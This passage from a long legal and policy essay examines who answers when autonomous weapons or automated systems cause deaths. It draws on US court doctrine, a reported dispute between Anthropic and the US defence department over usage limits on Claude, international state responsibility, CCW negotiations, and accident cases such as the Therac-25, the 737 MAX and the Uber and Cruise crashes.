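Victims' families can win a civil case with less proof of what the defendant was thinking than a criminal case requires, and a manufacturer usually has more money than an officer. In the United States, however, two court decisions are obstacles to such suits.

David Boyle, the co-pilot of a Marine helicopter, drowned in 1983 when it crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, a division of United Technologies. He argued that Boyle couldn't get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

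1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment often means trading safety against combat effectiveness. Federal law protects the government from lawsuits over such choices. He argued that if families could sue the supplier, it would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Boyle's family could have sued if the company had designed the same hatch for a commercial customer.

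These conditions are easier to apply to a hatch than to a recogniser. Nobody can write down exactly how a neural network should tell a rocket launcher from a lorry, so an army would probably specify how often it may be wrong. Suppose the contract allows one error in 100 launches. A developer whose recogniser errs once in 20 launches has not met the specification and can't use the defence. A developer who met it would have a better chance, although the family could reply that the army approved only an error rate and never considered the feature that caused this error.

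Another argument in Scalia's opinion might help the family. If a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has shown no particular interest in which way their hatches open, and the supplier can't claim that the government chose the design. A general-purpose AI model that the army buys off the shelf seems similar to the stock helicopter.

The requirement to warn keeps suppliers from hiding what they know. Sparrow argued that a manufacturer who warns the army about a weapon's errors passes the moral responsibility to the army. In an American court, the warning helps defeat the family's claim against the manufacturer, but the family has no claim against the government because the law protects its choice of design. The family therefore can't recover anything, even though the official who read the warning and bought the weapon anyway may be the obvious person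 to blame.

*Koohi v. United States* (1992) goes further. After the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and several companies that had helped make the ship's Aegis combat system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims. Congress has preserved the government's immunity from claims arising from combat "during time of war", and the judges applied this rule even though nobody had declared war. They extended the protection to the manufacturers, reasoning that armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom they direct force in combat, and that a lawsuit against the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly.

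The companies therefore didn't have to prove that Aegis met its specifications or that they had warned the Navy about anything. The judges worried that fear of lawsuits would make soldiers and sailors hesitate in battle. They also thought it made little sense to compensate the few victims of negligence when war deliberately injures so many others. The risk of hesitation is a good reason to protect a ship's crew, but a much weaker reason to protect an engineer, who has months to think and whose extra caution would mostly be welcome.

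People made the final decision on the Vincennes, and the families still couldn't sue anyone successfully, so replacing the captain with software would not have deprived them of a valid claim. In this part of American law, the gap in liability existed before anybody removed the last human. Germany's highest civil court also rejected compensation claims in 2016, from relatives of Afghans who died when a German colonel called in an air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz.

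*Koohi* binds only the federal courts in one part of the country, and its reasoning doesn't cover accidents in peacetime training, like the one that killed Boyle. A supplier is also in a weaker position if it did something the military hadn't approved. But if a drone that worked as the army had agreed destroyed a family's lorry in a war, the family would have a poor chance of winning a case against the supplier.

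In the Asser Institute's *"AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules"* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes new international rules that would make companies liable for the autonomous weapons they develop. This would give developers a financial reason to test in smoke, in snow and near schools. But Scalia's point about prices applies here too. If the manufacturer adds the expected compensation to its price, taxpayers will pay it in the end, and it might be simpler to make the state liable from the start.

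### A supplier that tried to limit use

A supplier could also try to prevent the harm by restricting what its customer may do. Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, prohibited the US military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a risk to the supply chain of the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors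 from subcontracting to the company.

The restriction gave Anthropic much less power than an operator has. The company told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", so it couldn't have stopped a particular strike. It could only rely on the customer to keep to the contract, and ask questions if it heard of a possible breach. Even asking questions carried a risk. The department cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and said this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

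On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers the risk that somebody will manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive. Anthropic could pose that risk without a kill switch because it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had done neither by openly enforcing the limits in its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

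The majority's remark about training weakens a developer's common excuse that it delivered the recogniser years ago. A supplier that retrains its model every few months during a war can't use that excuse as easily, because it may learn about errors while there is still time to correct them. The judges weren't, however, deciding who would answer for a wrongful strike.

The government holds that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a company may decline the government's business, but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies an essential product while reserving control over lawful uses. This position is reasonable, since voters can remove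 a government that fights a war badly but can't remove a software company. But a government that insists on full control should also accept most of the responsibility for how it uses the product, and *Koohi* shows how little victims can do to enforce that in an American court.

An American supplier currently seems to risk more by refusing some lawful uses of its model than by accepting them all. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A supplier that accepts every lawful use and warns the department that its model makes mistakes would meet one of the three *Boyle* conditions. Even if an off-the-shelf model failed the others, the reasoning in *Koohi* could protect the supplier from liability for the model's use in combat. The supplier might still deserve blame if it knew the model was too unreliable for a weapon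 that nobody supervises. It would probably reply that a competitor would have sold the army a similar model, which is the excuse Thompson rejects.

On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, made under a narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Claude stays excluded unless the full court rehears the case and changes the result.

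### States can be responsible without a guilty individual

Under international law, a state can be responsible even if no commander committed a crime and no engineer was negligent. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out the rules in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of soldiers on duty is attributable to their state even when they exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I likewise makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

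A state is responsible for the actions of the officer who launched the drone and the officials who approved it, so it can't escape liability by arguing that the software chose the target. Victims don't have to work out which of these people made the mistake, so the problem of many hands matters much less in a claim against a state than in a criminal trial. In 2022, for example, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in a war two decades earlier, and no Ugandan soldier had to be convicted first.

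Showing that the state breached an obligation is harder. The law of war doesn't prohibit every attack that kills civilians. If an army tested the drone thoroughly, took all feasible precautions and hit a lorry anyway, it may have broken no rule. If it removed the operator to save money, it may well have violated its duty to take precautions, even if every officer involved followed instructions. The state would then be responsible, though no individual could be convicted for the decision.

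Victims also need a court that can hear their claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Victims can't sue at the International Court of Justice themselves, because only states can, and only if the other state has accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who had died, without admitting legal liability. The families received some compensation, but it came eight years after the deaths and only because their government had pursued the case.

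Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016 to fill part of this gap. In ordinary life, harming someone can be a crime, a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation), or both. The law of war has well-developed rules about crimes but very little that resembles torts. Under Crootof's proposal, states would pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove intent or recklessness. In 2022 Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to civilians harmed by lawful attacks.

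Space law provides a precedent for this kind of strict liability. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

War torts would give an army a financial reason to keep a drone's operator. Removing the hypothetical drone's operator adds about nine wrongful strikes per 1,000 launches, which may currently cost the army nothing. If the state had to pay $1 million in compensation for each one, the extra strikes would cost about $9,000 per launch. An army that cared only about money would then keep the operator whenever doing so cost less than that.

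If states were strictly liable only for autonomous weapons, a state could avoid paying by adding a person who approved every strike without judging it. Crootof's later version removes that incentive because it covers every weapon. But it would also be much more expensive, and states that bomb other countries have little reason to agree to it. A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. War torts would concentrate liability on one defendant, but relatives might receive compensation without learning who made the decision.

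### Whom the official texts name

Governments often declare that humans will remain responsible for autonomous weapons. Whether such a declaration helps a victim depends on which humans it refers to and what happens if they fail in their duties.

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person in the loop. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible standard, and for some weapons careful human thought before the launch may be enough. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care"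 and follow the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons comes closest of all the official texts to naming a responsible person. It assigns duties by role. For many autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. If an approved drone later destroys a row of lorries, investigators will know whose approval to look for. But the directive is an internal policy, so it gives victims no right to sue, and an official does not commit a crime merely by approving a bad weapon.

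The directive's wording may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room for judgement. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in July, and it is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

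Most international discussion of autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states adopted eleven guiding principles. According to one, humans must stay responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another requires accountability for developing, deploying and using autonomous weapons, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

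The first of these principles rules out blaming the drone but doesn't identify who is to blame. An army could comply by making the commander, the developer or a committee responsible. The second points to the military chain of command, but people can pass responsibility up and down that chain. It also mentions development but adds no penalty for developers.

Diplomats have found it easier to agree on the responsibility of states. In its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022), the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons recognised that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including any that involve these weapons. The group also stated that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with the law of war. The report thus covers both states and, in general terms, some people, but all of them already had these obligations.

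The same group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible new instrument. According to *Box V* (2026), a statement by the pro-treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, the draft under discussion in March 2026 repeated that responsibility and accountability can't be transferred to machines and again referred to a chain of human command and control.

By July the draft contained more on what people must do before an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the main provisions in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). States would be allowed to use an autonomous weapon only if they could anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. They would have to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions, and make sure that the weapons identify and select targets predictably enough. The draft also contained specific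 measures for human judgement and control. The ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and wanted the others to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

Provisions like these could do more for responsibility than another declaration that humans are responsible. If they were binding and an army sent out the drone without ever testing it in smoke, the state would have broken the rule on testing, even if nobody could show that the commander or the developer was at fault for the destroyed lorry. But none of the provisions the ICRC singled out would give the lorry driver's family a court in which to claim compensation. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their report by consensus in September. They did so after changes to the July draft that treaty supporters thought seriously weakened it.

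### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' work, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil had presented the original group's joint statement. Pakistan, which has called for a ban for more than a decade, told the November conference that its decision would either establish or destroy the convention's credibility. Supporters argue that general rules written for human soldiers leave too many questions open, such as how long a weapon may search for targets on its own.

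Russia and the United States have long held that existing law is enough. American diplomats have added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that a treaty might prevent that benefit. India has called a binding instrument premature. China has supported a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can switch off after launch and that meet several other conditions. Such a ban would not cover most of the weapons in this debate.

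Opponents of a treaty are right that international law already applies to autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms this, and Russia and the United States accept it. An army that sends an unpredictable drone into a crowded district already violates the rule against indiscriminate attacks. But the existing rules leave how much testing is enough wide open to dispute, and a state that might face a claim will naturally argue for less.

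The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference but couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from the perspective of someone who wanted a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough.

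During the last night, supporters made a series of concessions on the wording. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to that too, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would bind anyone.

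Talks will therefore continue, but any member can still prevent them from producing a treaty. Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel landmines. When the CCW failed to ban the mines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside it, and more than 120 states signed it the following year. The United States and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would create new duties for the states that accepted it, but victims of an American or Russian drone would still have to rely on existing law.

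## Engineering accidents: who answered when many contributed

As of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon, so claims about who would answer for one still rest on readings of the law. Civilian accidents give some evidence of what happens in practice. Since the 1980s, patients, passengers and pedestrians have died in accidents to which many people contributed, and investigators, prosecutors and juries have had to decide who should answer. The best-known cases show who can end up in court and who can end up paying, but they aren't a random sample, since accidents that are settled quickly seldom become famous.

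### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold to hospitals in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Earlier models had hardware that blocked the strong beam if the target wasn't in place. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for this instead.

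In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake, then quickly moved the cursor back and changed it to electrons. The software ran several tasks at once, and one of them could miss a correction made within about eight seconds. The machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", and she pressed the key to proceed, because error messages were common and usually harmless. The patient died five months later. After the same fault injured a second patient in April, the clinic's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce it.

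The Therac-25 operator was the last human in this chain, but the main accounts don't treat her as the culprit. Leveson and Turner found that operators sometimes made errors, but that the main causes were the software and the poor engineering practices of the manufacturer, AECL. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that AECL's first safety analysis left out the software, although the machine's safety depended almost entirely on it. When the accidents began, investigators assumed the hardware was at fault and examined only that.

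Patients and their families sued and settled out of court. American regulators declared the machine defective and required AECL to correct it, but no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone. A single programmer had written the software over several years and left the company in 1986. Lawyers in one lawsuit couldn't get AECL to tell them anything about this person. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation, so we still know only part of how AECL developed and checked the software. The company was liable, but most of the explanation came from two academics who had no obligation to the victims.

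Leveson and Turner considered coding errors like these unusual. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to specify how the software should handle certain conditions. In the invented drone, the mistake could be an analyst's loose definition of a rocket launcher or a plan that never mentioned smoke, so the person most at fault may not have written any code.

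### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* puts the death toll at 193. Everyone in the chain of people involved left the last check to somebody else, and no computer played a part.

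The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, had the job of closing the doors but was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, Leslie Sabel, had to make sure somebody closed them, but left for the bridge thinking Stanley was on his way. The bosun was near the doors but didn't think closing them was his duty. The captain, David Lewry, couldn't see them from the bridge and followed the company's practice of assuming all was well unless somebody reported a problem. Some of the company's captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, and managers ashore had turned them down.

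Any of these people could have prevented the disaster, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. The judge who led the inquiry, Barry Sheen, also faulted Lewry, Sabel and Stanley, and said that "the disease of sloppiness" affected the company's management from top to bottom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*. Lewry lost his certificate for a year and Sabel for two. Stanley admitted his failure at once. The disaster haunted him and badly affected his health, work and family, according to KentOnline's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster*, which reported his death at 58.

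Prosecutors charged the ferry company and seven individuals, including former senior managers, with manslaughter. The trial collapsed in 1990 after 27 days, and all of them went free. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reports that the prosecution had alleged an "obvious" risk that the ship would sail with its doors open and capsize, but the judge said that the people involved hadn't found the risk obvious before the disaster. This reasoning gives some protection to an industry in which everybody is careless. If no ferry company fits warning lights, a manager who refuses them doesn't look reckless. It could also protect armies that all skipped the same test.

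Another weakness in the case against the company was that English law at the time let a jury convict a company of manslaughter only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. Prosecutors couldn't add up the smaller failures of several people, so the problem of many hands, which had given Sheen little trouble, was a serious obstacle in a criminal court. Parliament changed the rule in 2007, and a jury can now convict an organisation if bad management by its senior people was a substantial part of a gross breach of its duty of care.

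The disaster was also a major reason for the international safety management code for shipping, according to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The code requires each company to appoint someone ashore who monitors safety and has direct access to top management. Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance is very similar.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the 737 larger engines to compete with a new Airbus. Boeing had to position these engines differently on the wing, which changed the aircraft's aerodynamics (Fortune, 2024). It then added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading,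 and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to pull it up. The Indonesian crew had probably never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

Many people contributed. Boeing's engineers chose to rely on a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the Indonesian aircraft's sensor, and the airline's mechanics fitted it without catching the mistake.

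Even the courts and prosecutors describe the cause in ways that point to different people. The federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. Prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA about those changes but said they had no evidence that the deception contributed to the crashes, according to Fortune (2025). Yet the trial judge had held in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy "directly and proximately harmed" the victims' families, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. These positions are just about compatible, because the judge was deciding who counted as a victim, while the prosecutors were considering what they could prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

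Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. He worked on simulators, manuals and training, though people often call him a test pilot, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. The government said he had hidden a change to MCAS from the FAA, which then required less training for pilots. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. One juror saw a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying, and a former FAA engineer called Forkner "a small tooth on a small cog". According to Reuters (2022), the Justice Department had said in 2021 that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. Boeing's chief executive lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

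Boeing itself has never stood trial. In January 2021 it admitted responsibility for the conspiracy and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if it kept to the terms. According to Michigan Public (2021), $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, $500 million went into a fund for the bereaved families, and $1.7 billion, more than three times the families' share, went to airlines that had been unable to fly their planes.

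In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. The department then gave up on a conviction and signed a *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) in May 2025. It requires Boeing to pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million to the families, about $1.3 million for each person who died, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Boeing's board must also answer to the families by holding a meeting with any who want to come and discussing the company's conduct with them.

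O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to The Texas Lawbook, he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" and called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession. But he found that prosecutors hadn't acted in bad faith. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenges. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), their lawyer complained that the court had told them in 2023 that they were too early and now told them they were too late. The court refused to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The agreement runs for two years, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks it.

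Boeing admitted to a fraud that its employees committed on its behalf, and the company paid. The only employee tried over it was acquitted, and no individual has been convicted. The admission and the acquittal don't strictly conflict, because the charges were different and a company may confess for commercial reasons.

Families have done better in civil courts. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, so civil juries decide only how much it must pay. In 2026 one jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The award is more than 20 times each victim's share under the 2025 agreement.

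### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

In a 2019 paper on moral crumple zones, Elish pointed out that they protect the technology at the expense of the nearest human, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the panel had misled the operators.

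Calling someone a moral crumple zone therefore means claiming that they had little real control and that they took more of the blame than that control justified. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a good test of both claims.

One of Uber's experimental cars was driving itself at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road at a point with no crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't prosecute, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians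 outside crossings. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to prevent false alarms, and had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving.

Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact. She had spent much of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and Arizona for lax oversight. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

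In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to brake, so Vasquez had real control and neglected it, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because they tend to stop watching after a machine has made the right choice for hours. Uber had also removed the colleague who might have noticed. Vasquez and the people who designed her job all deserved some blame, but only she was prosecuted.

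Forkner may be the better example of a crumple zone, which doesn't have to be at the end of the chain. He wasn't in either cockpit, and he hadn't designed MCAS or decided that it should rely on one sensor, but he was the only person prosecutors charged.

The last human doesn't always take the blame, either. The operator in Tyler pressed the key that delivered an overdose, but accounts of the accident mostly mention her for helping to find the fault. The difference may be that Stanley was asleep and Vasquez had a television show on her phone, whereas the Tyler operator was visibly doing her job. If so, whether the operator of the hypothetical drone is blamed depends a lot on what the records show. In the earlier example, 49 of every 50 vehicles that the recogniser proposed were real launchers. An operator who confirms the fiftieth after a one-second glance is behaving as most people would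 after 49 correct proposals, but a log of that glance would look very bad in court.

### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury compared the company's fault with the driver's, which no jury ever did for Uber and its driver in Tempe. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

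McGee admitted that he had been distracted, and settled separately. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, and that the system was defective because it didn't recognise the parked car and brake. In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

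The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own percentage, so Tesla owed about $43 million. The other $86 million was McGee's share, and few drivers could pay that much. Dividing liability among several parties can therefore leave a victim with less money, even if everyone agrees on who was at fault. If nobody had been driving, the jury could not have assigned 67 percent of the fault to a driver, and Tesla might have owed the whole $129 million. In a civil claim for a fixed loss, removing the last human can shift liability to the manufacturer.

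The jury punished only Tesla, adding $200 million in punitive damages that brought the company's total to $243 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That objection is weak if punishment should match what a defendant did, because the driver's carelessness doesn't make Tesla's conduct any better. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would matter much more if it were true.

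Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, arguing that the car had no design defect and that Florida law doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a driver's error, according to CBT News. The victims' lawyer replies that the verdict already reflects shared responsibility. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages, Electrek reported. On the figures above, that would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. It would also make the punitive damages depend on the driver's share of the fault, since Tesla's compensatory damages are low partly because McGee was so careless. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which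 supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be watching the road. A robotaxi has no driver to do that, so it is the closest civilian parallel to a kill chain with the last human removed.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out its standard response of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

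A human driver who knowingly drove on with a person under the car would deserve serious blame. The taxi couldn't deserve any, and its engineers may not have thought of this situation. If they had no good reason to think of it, the dragging would be a real responsibility gap for blame by Himmelreich's definition. But somebody who designs a car to move off after a collision should arguably consider what might be underneath it.

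Cruise still faced heavy consequences, mainly for how it dealt with regulators afterwards. In its first meetings with them, its staff didn't mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but the connection was poor and some officials never saw that part. On 24 October, California suspended the company's permits to operate without drivers. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives in December. It later paid fines of $112,500 to a state regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 in a deferred prosecution agreement. Its settlement with the injured woman was reportedly worth between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

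With no driver to share the fault, responsibility for the taxi's part in the accident fell on Cruise almost immediately, and nobody had to work out which engineer had written the faulty manoeuvre. The company recalled 950 cars to correct the software. No individual faced criminal charges over the dragging, though a human driver who had done the same thing might well have gone to prison.

Britain has written this shift into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants to sell a self-driving car must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge that person with speeding, dangerous driving or any other offence arising from how it drives. The user must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy, and take over if the car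 alerts them to do so in good time. A licensed operator oversees journeys in vehicles that carry only passengers.

If the car runs a red light, a regulator can fine the company, order it to change the software or withdraw its authorisation, but the company doesn't simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The manager it nominates to answer for that information can also be guilty. This is a modest version of Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, but the manager answers for the truth of what the company said and not for every crash. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays victims without waiting for any of this and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has said it will bring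 the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

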